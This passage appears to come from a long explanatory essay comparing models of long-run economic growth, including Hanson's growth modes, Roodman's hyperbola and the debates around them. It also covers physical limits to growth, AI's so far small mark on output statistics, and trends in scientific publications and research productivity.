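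His other main objection is that the model describes a loop that has broken. More people produced more ideas, which led to more people, until around 1880, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. As Davidson notes, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. Advanced AI might restore the loop if people could use extra output to build more machines that produce ideas, and he would then take the accelerating model seriously again. But a model that assumes the loop is already working can't predict when someone will restore it, so he gives its dates little weight in forecasting advanced AI.

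### A few steps

Historians have often divided the same history into successive stages of foraging, farming, and industry. Hanson turned this sequence into a model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000).

Growth in total output can accelerate even if each sector grows at a constant rate. Suppose an old economy doubles every 900 years and a new sector, initially a thousandth of its size, doubles every 15 years. At first, total output grows by less than 0.1% a year. After a century, the new sector makes up about 9% of the total, which now grows by 0.5% a year. The two parts are equal after 152 years, when total growth is 2.3% a year, and after 200 years it exceeds 4%. Someone who saw only the total would see two centuries of acceleration.

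Hanson fitted this kind of sum to DeLong's preferred series, which includes the adjustment for new goods. He replaced the population guesses for years before 10,000 BCE with newer ones and extended the series back to 2 million BCE, which gave him 54 data points. A sum of four exponentials fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004.

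Three of the four terms correspond to familiar stages. The hunting term doubles every 230,000 years, the farming term every 860 and the industry term every 15. The fourth doubles every 58 years and is the largest from 1730 to 1903. Hanson could not say what it stood for, and it seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows.

He therefore tried a formula that lets two modes blend. If x is the output of the old mode and y that of the new one, the total is

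(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum of the exponential terms. A larger a makes the switch between modes sharper, as happens when the new mode replaces the old one. When a is between 0 and 1, each mode makes the other more productive and the switch takes longer. With this formula, Hanson needed only three exponential terms to fit the data, and the average error was 1.7%.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it becomes the larger part | Faster than the previous mode by a factor of |
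|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | about 150 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 |

The comparison for hunting is with the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. The estimate of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, and Hanson points out that farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For the change to industry, the estimate is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry gave farmers better tools.

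The fitted curve is still approaching a doubling time of 6.3 years, a pace the world economy has never reached. The change to industry is so slow that Hanson estimates it reaches its midpoint only in 2020. He repeated the claim in 2004 in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, writing that the economy was doubling every 15 years but slowly approaching a "real" industrial doubling time of about six years.

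### The forecast of a fourth mode

To forecast what comes after industry, Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode had been about 145 to 250 times faster than the one before. He divided 6.3 years by each of the three estimated factors and got doubling times of 2.3, 2.1 and 1.3 weeks. He remarked on how precise the estimate was for such an extraordinary growth rate.

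He used a similar method to estimate when the next mode would begin. The hunting mode added about 8.9 doublings of output to those that would have happened without it, the farming mode added 7.6, and industry had already added more than 9.2. If industry lasted for only as many added doublings as farming or hunting, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, both before he wrote. Brain growth lasted for about 16 doublings, and if industry lasted for as many, the next mode would begin in 2072. He also counted only the doublings of the dominant mode itself, which gave 2067, 2075 and 2120.

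Hanson illustrated the result with a transition that starts to affect growth noticeably in 2041. Within six years, the economy would grow by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He thought people would find this too fantastic to take seriously, but argued that an accurate forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic.

Hanson's forecast changed between 1998 and 2000. In June 1998, he expected a new growth mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). By March 2000 he had extended the deadline to a century, and he said he was basically predicting a "singularity" (Hanson 2000, *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*). In the May revision, he gave figures in weeks and found it hard to escape the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely. In the December version of *Long-Term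 Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000), he kept the same three modes, each about a hundred times faster than the one before. He wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured "in days, not years". The change of unit makes little difference, since 1.3 weeks is nine days, but "weakly" is more cautious than the May wording.

Hanson (1998) reached a later date in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* by analyzing the supply of and demand for investment instead of the historical sequence. He expected historical trends to bring very fast growth in about another 150 years.

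Hanson checked how his models would have performed in the past. Using data up to 1900, the four-term sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in DeLong's series it grew 37-fold. The blended model, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the midpoint of industrialisation at 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the doubling time of industry, 6.4 years, was close to what it would estimate with another century of data. Hanson concluded that his models were better at estimating speeds than dates.

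This forecast rests on only three speed-ups. One compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of an economy, and Hanson admits that the two are not directly comparable. Another depends on how fast hunters multiplied, for which he had two population estimates. The first, inferred by geneticists, was about 10,000 people around 2 million BCE, but Roodman objects that this is the number of people from whom everyone alive today descends, not the number alive at the time. The second was half a million people around 750,000 BCE, but Roodman found that the area and density in the original paper multiply to 9.65 million. Kenneth Weiss, who wrote the paper, readily assumed that he had made a mistake. Only the third speed-up, from farming to industry, has reasonably good data on at least one side.

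The apparent precision also depends on the formula. In the four-term sum, the earlier speed-ups imply the next doubling time could be about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, an 80-fold range. The sum fits almost as well as the blended model and did better in the test from 1900.

### Whether the early data can decide

Hanson's step models have a lower average error than the hyperbola (2% against 10%), but they also have more adjustable numbers (eight each against three). A model with more adjustable numbers almost always fits the points more closely, whether or not it describes what happened. Roodman's percentiles don't provide a fair comparison either, because he fitted only his own family of curves. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats the question as open. Growth has clearly been much faster since the industrial revolution than before it, but either continuous acceleration or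 a new growth mode could explain that.

Ben Garfinkel, who studies the governance of AI, has argued that figures for the period before 1500 are too poor to show whether growth followed one accelerating curve or a few steps. He fitted an equation like Kremer's to population estimates up to 1700 and got a value for B somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth, so the estimates do not show that growth accelerated during the farming era. He had too little confidence in the data to count this as evidence against acceleration. But if the data are inconclusive, he thinks other historical evidence deserves as much weight as the simplicity of a single equation. Foragers, farmers and industrial workers lived in very different economies. Farmers could accumulate animals and cleared land, which foragers on the move could not, and industrial societies no longer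 depended on muscle, wood and wind. It would not be surprising if each kind of economy had its own maximum growth rate.

Garfinkel favours a less tidy alternative to the hyperbola than Hanson's. He suspects that growth in each era was irregular, with a rough upper limit. He also cites studies that use radiocarbon dates to track ancient populations. In these studies, growth surged at different times in different regions, apparently when people there took up intensive farming. Christiano was sceptical because researchers might be dating the start of intensive farming to whenever they see growth pick up, in which case the match would prove nothing. Garfinkel accepted that this was possible.

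Christiano also disputed the calculation about the farming era. He proposed comparing totals over long periods, where errors matter less. If the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BCE onward would have produced a 13,000-fold increase by the year 0. No estimate allows an increase close to that size. He conceded that the argument is much weaker if the population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, because the earlier increase would then be about 100-fold, which is possible. The Census Bureau's collection includes estimates above and below a doubling for that period. The argument therefore depends heavily on the two centuries after 1500, when potatoes and maize from the Americas were helping to feed more people in the Old World. Garfinkel considers the boost from these crops a fluke that tells us little about how growth normally behaves,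 though he grants that it could also be seen as a result of technological progress, since ships were needed to carry the crops across.

World output adds less to this argument than it may seem to, because almost all of its growth before 1500 was population growth. In Roodman's series, income per person rises by about 40% between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while population rises more than a hundredfold. DeLong even derived his income figures from population growth. A finding that output grew faster as it got larger before 1500 therefore mostly repeats Kremer's result, using many of the same population estimates.

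Roodman's other fits show that gradual acceleration is much easier to see in population than in income per person. For population alone he got much the same B as for output, although falling birth rates delayed the median date of infinity to 2175. The model fitted income per person badly. In the median simulation, income reached infinity by 6600 BCE, because actual income barely moved for thousands of years and then rose very suddenly. The fit was equally poor for France, which he used to represent the richest economies.

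The usual way of plotting the data makes the single curve look even more convincing. Hanson plotted output against the number of years before 2050 on a logarithmic scale, with 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years evenly spaced. Roodman used the same kind of scale but ended it in 2047, when his model had output becoming infinite. A hyperbola that reaches infinity on the end date becomes a straight line, and the farming and industrial revolutions look like ripples along it. The scale also stretches recent history. The years from 1950 to 2019 take up two-thirds as much space as the ten thousand years before the year 1 if the scale ends in 2050, but only a quarter as much if it ends in 2150. Hanson called his choice of date somewhat arbitrary and added a second chart, which has no end date because it plots growth rates directly against the size of the economy. Its points are more scattered, and he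 thought they looked like a staircase.

Roodman accepted much of Garfinkel's case. He wrote that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and that his own test had shown that nineteenth-century growth was more than random variation around a smooth curve. But he thought Garfinkel had spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's model, when any value above zero eventually leads to infinity. Garfinkel's range of −0.2 to 0.5 excludes 1, but the positive values in it would still produce a singularity.

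Roodman also wanted both sides to state what kind of errors their models allow. If any errors are allowed, every curve fits the data. A proper model assumes, for example, that errors at different dates are unrelated, so a long run of errors in one direction counts against it. Kremer had checked this, but Hanson had not. Still, Roodman admitted that with data this bad, advanced mathematics might not be more informative than an ordinary argument.

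His most important reply was that steps do not make a future acceleration less likely. Hanson's steps lead to an economy that doubles in weeks, and if the pattern continued, another revolution could follow within days, with a doubling time of seconds. That sequence also approaches infinity at a finite date. Christiano agreed that the choice of reading would not much change his expectations. On either reading, growth has sometimes sped up and might do so again soon. The choice does affect how much warning there would be. A single curve with B of 0.55 passes through every intermediate growth rate, while a new mode could remain a negligible part of the economy until a few years before it takes over.

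Growth since 2000 offers a more direct test than any ancient data. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. For 2020, Roodman's model gives a median of 7%, even though he fitted it to data up to 2019, and Hanson's blended model implies about 5.5%, halfway between the rates of farming and industry, because he puts the midpoint of the transition in that year. Hanson's plain sum implies about 4.6%. If we extend DeLong's allowance for new goods beyond 2000, actual growth was about 4.4%, close to the plain sum. In the plain sum, the industrial economy took over around 1903 and has doubled every 15 years since.

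## Consumption, energy use and output growth since 1950

Since about 1950, governments have published regular figures for what their countries produce and use, so arguments about growth no longer have to rely on guesses. People already used doubling times before those figures existed. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams wrote *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography in which he measured progress by the world's coal output. He said it had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900.

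Adams counted the usable power from coal rather than its tonnage. He reckoned that a ton of coal gave three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. Doubling every ten years over that period makes a 64-fold increase in power, so the tonnage only had to grow 16- to 21-fold, or double every 14 or 15 years. He also applied the rule to ocean steamers, starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving every ten years to get 234 horsepower for 1835. He thought that accurate enough, but the figure came from the rule itself and so hardly tested it.

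A steady ten-year doubling is exponential growth at a constant rate. Adams's law of acceleration required slower doublings in earlier centuries, for which he had no statistics. He suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, carried the same rate back to 1400 and left the corrections to statisticians. He expected the ten-year pace to continue, and predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. At that pace, power would have grown about a thousandfold during the twentieth century. World energy use grew roughly tenfold, and better engines could make up only a small part of the difference. Adams was right, though, that the scientists of 1850 had assumed such growth could not last, and that many of them died still believing it.

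### The Great Acceleration

The best-known modern collection of rising curves is a set of 24 graphs from environmental science. An international research programme first published them in 2004, and *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) updated them. Twelve track human activity, including population, output, energy, fertiliser and water use, and twelve track the condition of the planet, including carbon dioxide and tropical forests. The researchers began the graphs in 1750 to capture the industrial revolution, and were surprised to find that the most dramatic change, which they called the Great Acceleration, came after about 1950.

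The name "Great Acceleration" can mislead readers into thinking that the graphs show doubling times getting shorter. The graphs plot amounts on ordinary scales, where steady exponential growth also bends sharply upwards near the end. A quantity that grew by exactly 3% a year from 1750 to 2010 would see 83% of its total increase after 1950, even though its growth rate never changed. World output growth did speed up after the Second World War, from about 2% a year between 1913 and 1950 to about 5% in the next two decades. However, that was a single rise in the growth rate, and the graphs cannot show whether the rate has kept rising since.

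Some curves had already flattened by 2010. The number of large dams had levelled off because there are only so many large rivers. The catch of wild sea fish had stagnated since the late 1980s because fleets had exhausted the stocks, and fish farms supplied further growth in consumption. Farmland expanded more slowly as farmers got more from each field. The ozone hole had stabilised because governments had regulated the chemicals that caused it. The use of water, fertiliser and paper had levelled off in rich countries but was still rising worldwide. Steffen and colleagues also judged that exponential population growth was over.

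The Potsdam Institute's *Supplementary Materials for the Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) extends the graphs to 2024, and Globaia's *The Great Acceleration* extends them to 2025 where data exist. Two of the planetary series stop in 2000, and the last two population figures are projections. Both updates replace motor vehicles and international tourism with treaties on infrastructure and the number of transistors on a microprocessor. Transistor counts have grown far faster than almost anything else on the list, so the 24 graphs are not a neutral sample of how fast the world is changing. Globaia also offers a logarithmic view, which is better suited to judging acceleration.

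### Doubling times then and now

World output grew by more than 5.5% a year from 1950 to 1970 according to DeLong's estimates, and by about 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973 according to Maddison's. Since 2000, growth has averaged 2.8% a year according to Human Progress, a website on living standards, but 3.7% in the series that Roodman used. Much of this gap probably comes from how statisticians convert currencies. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries gives more weight to China and India, whose economies have grown fastest.

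Output per head is the closest long series to consumption per head, since households consume more than half of what the world produces. The match is loose because consumption grows more slowly than output when a country invests a rising share of its income, as China did in the 2000s. A chart in RNA News' *Growth of global GDP per capita has been remarkably steady over the past three decades* shows world output per head, adjusted for inflation, rising from just over $11,000 in 1994 to about $21,000 in 2024. That is growth of 2.2% a year, compared with about 2.9% in Maddison's figures for 1950 to 1973.

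Primary energy is energy in the form people take from nature, such as crude oil or sunlight. Material extraction is the total weight of crops, wood, fuels, ores, sand and stone that people take in a year. The United Nations' resource panel estimates that it rose from about 31 billion tonnes in 1970 to 107 billion in 2024. The table's energy and material figures are approximate, especially before 1970.

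| Quantity | Doubling time around 1950–1975, years | Doubling time in about the last 25 years, years |
|---|---|---|
| World output | 13 to 15 | 19 to 25 |
| Output per head (for 1994–2024 in the last column) | 24 | 32 |
| Primary energy use | just under 20 | about 40 |
| Material extraction | a little over 20 | about 26 |

All four doubling times have lengthened, and the one for energy has roughly doubled. Material extraction, unusually, grew slowly in the last quarter of the twentieth century and then sped up again after 2000, as China built cities, roads and factories, so a slowdown in one of these series is not always permanent. Production of some materials has grown much faster than the total. Plastic production, for instance, rose from 1.5 million tonnes in 1950 to more than 400 million in 2023, according to Globaia, doubling every nine years on average.

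The slowdown looks smaller over a longer period. The University of Groningen, which hosts the Maddison Project, reports that world output per head rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, which implies an average doubling time of 53 years. Output per head is now doubling more slowly than in the post-war boom but faster than its average over those two centuries.

GDP growth between 2012 and 2021 was among the slowest in forty years in most regions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's how global GDP has changed over the past 40 years*, though the period includes the pandemic and the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis. Climate researchers do not assume that growth will recover. In a middle-of-the-road scenario cited by Human Progress, world output grows by about 2% a year to 2100, doubling every 35 years.

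### Whether growth has already peaked

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that the slowdown is a reason to doubt any new acceleration. Elsewhere he makes the same point as the reader who answered Christiano, that growth has fallen from about 6% a year to about 3% over the three doublings since 1965. He finds no earlier case of such a slowdown. The three doublings before 1715, for example, took more than two thousand years and led into the industrial revolution. Starting from 1955 gives four doublings and much the same fall in the growth rate.

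This is a fair test of the long-run argument, because people who expect acceleration also count in doublings. With Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for B, three doublings should roughly triple the growth rate, from 6% to about 19%. The actual rate is about a sixth of that. Vinding adds that Roodman's model has fit the data increasingly poorly since 1980.

The evidence for calling the slowdown "unprecedented" is limited, however. World output has doubled about sixteen times since 10,000 BCE, which gives only five separate runs of three doublings, and the figures for the early runs are rough guesses. Vinding himself calls the slowdown weak evidence, to be considered alongside other signs.

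Slower population growth also accounts for about 1.2 of the 3 percentage points that output growth has lost. World population was growing by a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and now grows by less than 1%. The rest of the decline is slower growth per person. Some of that was bound to happen, because in the 1950s and 1960s Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding and adopting technology that the United States already had, which they could do only once. In the leading economies, where new technology has to come first, income per head has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, without speeding up or clearly slowing down. This record is weak evidence both for conclusion (a), that growth will speed up, and for a lasting decline.

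Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who writes the blog Cold Takes, replied to Vinding in an online discussion. He strongly agreed that the slowdown matters. He wrote that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10%. His actual estimate was above 50%, almost entirely because of what he expected from AI. He used the long history of growth only to argue that an explosion is not too strange to consider. Vinding thought this still accepted the possibility too readily, since he saw no reason to expect computer hardware to improve at an explosive rate.

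The two men agree that growth has slowed and that the recent record alone makes explosive growth unlikely. They disagree about whether some new cause will accelerate growth, and fifty more years of output data would not have settled that in advance.

### Why the acceleration stopped

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with Christiano, dates the end of the acceleration to about 1960. He plotted the doubling time of world output against the number of years before 2020, with both on logarithmic scales. For most of history the points lay close to a straight line heading towards a doubling time of zero early in this century. After about 1960, doubling times stopped falling and the points left the line.

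Alexander gives the same explanation as Davidson, that more wealth stopped leading to more people and therefore to more ideas. Machines did much of the work that a larger population would have done, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". Countries still got more researchers by sending more people to university, but that has a limit, and ideas may be getting harder to find. Like Davidson, Alexander thought AI might restore this feedback loop.

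Like Hanson's and Roodman's charts, this one depends on its end date. When one reader measured the years back from 2050 or 2100, the recent points moved closer together and a straight line nearly fitted them all. He also noticed that Alexander had left out some dates, including the periods when output fell. Alexander replied that Christiano had plotted doubling times against the size of the economy instead, and that this version has the same bend.

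The slowdown is therefore real, but slower population growth does not explain its timing well. World population growth began to slow in the 1960s. Children born in 1965 could not have become researchers much before 1990, but world output growth had already fallen in the 1970s. The end of post-war catch-up and the oil crises are more plausible causes of that fall, so restoring the feedback loop would not bring back the catch-up growth of the 1960s. Smaller families could still explain why growth in the richest countries, where most researchers worked, did not accelerate during the twentieth century, since families there had become smaller long before 1960.

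### What physical limits rule out

Even steady growth leads to impossible quantities if it continues for long enough. Energy use that grows by 2.3% a year increases about tenfold each century (1.023^100 ≈ 10). Using a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, Karnofsky reports in *This Can't Go On* that at this rate humanity would use as much energy as the entire Sun produces within about 1,400 years. The galaxy has about 100 billion (10^11) stars, so using the energy of all of them would take only 1,100 years more, a century for each factor of ten. Karnofsky isn't sure that an average star is as bright as the Sun, but a tenfold error in the estimate of the galaxy's energy would move the date by only a century.

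The limit on Earth is nearer. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches the planet at about 170,000 trillion watts. Energy use would match the sunlight after just under four tenfold increases, which would take under 400 years at 2.3% annual growth. At the slower pace since 2000, each tenfold increase takes more than 130 years, so energy use would reach the limit in a little over 500 years.

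Karnofsky applies similar reasoning to output. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it is 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, even at the speed of light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. If output doubled every year, it would reach that size in less than 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in less than 20.

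The three dates differ so much because the limit allows about 233 doublings, however quickly they happen. Even that number is less certain for output than for energy, because economists measure output by its value, and people often pay more for a better product that contains no more material, such as a new medicine or film. Karnofsky grants that an atom might support several present-day economies, but only after changes far greater than any in history. An economy could in principle also grow without using more energy, but all further growth would then have to come from increases in output per unit of energy, which has risen worldwide by 1 or 2% a year since 2000.

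These calculations put a limit on how long growth can last, but they do not show whether the next few doublings will be faster or slower. Five doublings would make the economy 32 times as large. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach 640 trillion watts, less than 0.4% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Total energy supply therefore does not limit how fast those five doublings could happen, though the time needed to build power stations, mines and factories might.

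The growth rate of world output has fallen by half. Vinding suggests that growth might already be slowing because the limits are only hundreds or thousands of years away, but on a logistic curve this cannot be the reason. Energy use is now about 1/8,500 of the sunlight limit, and at that fraction of its ceiling, a logistic curve's growth rate has fallen by only about 0.01%.

Particular technologies can be much closer to their limits than the economy as a whole. Vinding points out that electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of the energy they receive into useful work, so their efficiency cannot double, and he takes this as a reason to expect slower growth. Other processes have far more room to improve. A good heat pump delivers about four units of heat for each unit of electricity, while the theoretical maximum is about thirty when it is 10°C colder outside than in. A typical field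 turns about 0.1% of the sunlight it receives into food. A list of technologies near their limits shows where growth will have to stop, but not whether it will continue elsewhere.

### AI in the output and productivity figures

National statistics so far show no sign of a new acceleration in world output due to AI. Our World in Data extended its long-run series to 2025 in July 2026, but full-year figures for 2026 do not exist yet. The International Monetary Fund estimates that the world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025, close to its average since 2000 and about a tenth of the threshold for explosive growth.

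AI's clearest effect in the United States is on spending. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers, related equipment and software accounted for 92% of American output growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. This figure measures spending on data centres, among other things, and not the extra output from using AI. It also exaggerates the gain to American output, because companies imported much of the equipment and statisticians subtract imports elsewhere in the accounts.

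If AI makes workers more productive, the effect should appear in output per hour. American output per hour grew faster in 2025 than it did on average in the 2010s. But it also grew quickly in 2020, mainly because lockdowns put many low-paid workers out of work, which raised the average among those still working. One year of fast growth is therefore weak evidence for any particular cause.

A modest effect of AI on growth would be hard to detect in world output. Suppose AI raised growth from 3% to 3.5% a year, which would shorten the doubling time from 23 years to 20. World growth in any one year typically differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points, so it would take about 36 years of data to be reasonably confident that the half-point increase was real. A rise to 10% or 30% a year would be clear almost at once. The figures therefore rule out explosive growth up to 2025, but they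 are consistent with AI having a small effect on growth or none.

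## Counts of scientific work and of its results

Population and output figures alone cannot test Kremer's assumption that more people produce more ideas. Counts of scientific papers seem to offer a more direct test, and journals go back to 1665, though these counts measure how much research people publish, which may differ from how much they discover.

### What Price counted

In 1947, Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who later became a historian of science, stacked volumes of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society* by decade and noticed that their number doubled about every 15 years. In 1951, he showed that papers in one branch of mathematics had accumulated exponentially from 1760 to 1880. He later extended his counts to journals, scientists and papers in all fields. In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, he concluded that the number of journals had doubled every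 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century, as Pendlebury recounts in *Science's Go-Go Growth*.

Price calculated that about 87% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive in the 1960s. If the total number of people who have ever been scientists doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold in 45 years, roughly the length of a career. Seven-eighths of them must therefore have started within the last 45 years. This high share isn't evidence of acceleration, because steady exponential growth would have produced the same share in 1700 or 1800. Scientists in any generation could have used it to conclude that they were living through an unprecedented boom.

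Price did not expect the boom to last. Scientists were multiplying much faster than the population, and he joked that at that rate there would soon be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog, a line quoted in Science Surf's *Doubling time*. He expected growth to follow a logistic curve and suspected that science had already passed the halfway point in the 1940s or 1950s. A quantity cannot double again after the halfway point of a logistic curve, but the number of papers has since doubled more than four times. Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim, in an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, also found that publications were still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. Price was probably right that there is a ceiling, since the share of people who can work as scientists is limited, but he placed it far too low.

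### Steady growth or acceleration

Two later studies with overlapping authors give very different impressions of whether science has accelerated. In the earlier study, *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) sorted the 756 million references in 38.5 million publications from 1980 to 2012 by the year of the cited work. The number of references to each year's work grew by 0.45% a year until about 1750, by 2.35% until the 1920s and by 8.13% until about 2000. The doubling times were 156, 30 and 9 years, which looks like strong acceleration.

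Much of the last increase probably comes from the method. Scientists cite recent work more often than older work, so a count of references makes the literature seem to grow faster than it does. If the number of papers grows by 5% a year and the chance that a paper is cited falls by 3% with each year of its age, references counted by publication year will grow by about 8% a year. Another year of age makes little difference to how often centuries-old work is cited, so this effect inflates recent growth much more than early growth. Bornmann and Mutz acknowledged the problem. When they counted publications from 1980 to 2012 instead of references, they found growth of only 2.96% a year, a doubling every 23.7 years.

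In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined four publication databases, the oldest of which starts in 1665, and calculated the total number of publications that had appeared by each year up to 2018. They estimated the missing early figures for the other three databases, so the rates before 1900 are less certain. A single exponential curve fitted the totals better than a single logistic curve and gave growth of 4.10% a year, a doubling every 17.3 years. The fit improved further when they let the growth rate change at dates estimated from the data.

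| Period | Growth, % a year | Doubling time, years |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87 | 24.5 |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62 | 12.6 |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78 | 18.7 |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08 | 14.0 |

Growth sped up early in the nineteenth century and again after 1952, but was slower in between. At these rates, the stock of publications grew about 13,000-fold between 1815 and 2018, and its growth rate was slightly lower at the end than at the beginning. On a hyperbola with Roodman's B of 0.55, a 13,000-fold increase would have raised the growth rate more than 180-fold. Papers have instead doubled about as often as the industrial economy in Hanson's plain sum. Their doubling time lengthened after 1881 and, although it shortened again after 1952, did not return to 12.6 years, so these counts don't show the steadily shortening doubling times that would support conclusion (a), that growth will accelerate further.

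The exact rate depends on the database. Web of Science, the source for the 2.96% figure, includes fewer journals than the others, and its coverage changes over time. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study which found that the number of articles in it grew by 34% between 2000 and 2008. Only half of this increase came from growth in science, and the rest came from adding journals that already existed.

Bornmann and colleagues cite a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. The scientists put their names on more papers over time, but they also had more co-authors. After dividing the credit for each paper among its co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that the publication rate per scientist had not risen overall. The growth in papers therefore mostly reflects growth in the number of researchers.

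### More research for the same improvement

Researchers and their funding are inputs to science, papers are its output, and its results are things such as a new theory, a better crop or a longer life. Price estimated that the number of important discoveries had doubled only about every 20 years, while the number of papers doubled every 15. At those rates, papers increase 16-fold over 60 years and important discoveries 8-fold, so the number of papers per important discovery doubles. The estimate depends on which discoveries count as important, but economists have since found a similar gap with more precise measures.

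Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with the improvements it produced. They defined research productivity as

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

They usually estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of such workers the money could hire, so rising salaries aren't counted as more research.

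"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to measure research productivity in computing. With continuous compounding, that is growth of 35% a year (ln 2 / 2). The paper adds up the relevant research spending of chip makers and their suppliers and finds that the effective number of researchers grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, so if the number in 1971 is set at 1, productivity fell from 35% to 35% / 18, or 1.9%. At the productivity of 2014, a research workforce the size of the one in 1971 would have doubled the number of transistors every 36 years. An 18-fold fall over 43 years is a halving about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort about every decade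 to keep Moore's law going.

Whether ideas got harder to find depends on the unit used to measure progress. The number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so a doubling in 2014 added about 3 million times as many transistors as one in 1971, with only 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher achieved far more, measured in transistors added per chip. But the doubling-time argument concerns percentage growth, and Bloom and colleagues chose the right unit for that.

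"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also compares research effort with its results in crops, medicine and the American economy. For corn and soybeans, it compares growth in yields with research on better seeds. Including research on protecting crops gives smaller declines in yield growth per unit of research. For medicine, it divides the number of new drugs approved each year by research effort. For the whole economy, it measures results by growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

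| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The whole-economy figure alone could mislead, because total research can rise without faster growth even if nothing has become harder to discover. This could happen if researchers spread out over more products, with each product getting the same attention as before and improving just as fast. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies to rule this out as the full explanation, and found that research productivity fell within them too. The blog Nintil notes that a later study using the same method found a decline outside the United States.

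For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the number of published clinical trials, their measure of research effort, with the years of life saved. In 1985, there were more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published trial. By 2006, there was just over one. The number of trials had grown much faster than the gains in survival. Some of those gains came from earlier diagnosis and less smoking, so the ratio is a rough measure of the trials' contribution.

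Chips, crops and medicine kept improving, but steady improvement required growing research effort, and any model of future growth has to take that into account.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

Another way to measure results is to ask whether a paper changes what later scientists build on. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index:

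CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's score is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. For example, if 7 later papers cite only the paper, 3 cite both and 10 cite only its references, the score is (7 − 3) / 20, or 0.2. The score is 1 if every later paper counted cites the paper and none of its references, and −1 if every one cites both. The average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010.

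If a paper has no references, B and R are zero, and a single later citation gives it the maximum score of 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found about 970,000 papers with this score in the original data. A software bug had left them out of the published charts of the distribution, although the averages included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these papers, just over 4% of the total, almost all of the decline disappeared. They then checked the originals of 100 papers with no recorded references in another database, SciSciNet, and found that 93 did have references. Such errors were more common for older papers, which made older science look more disruptive.

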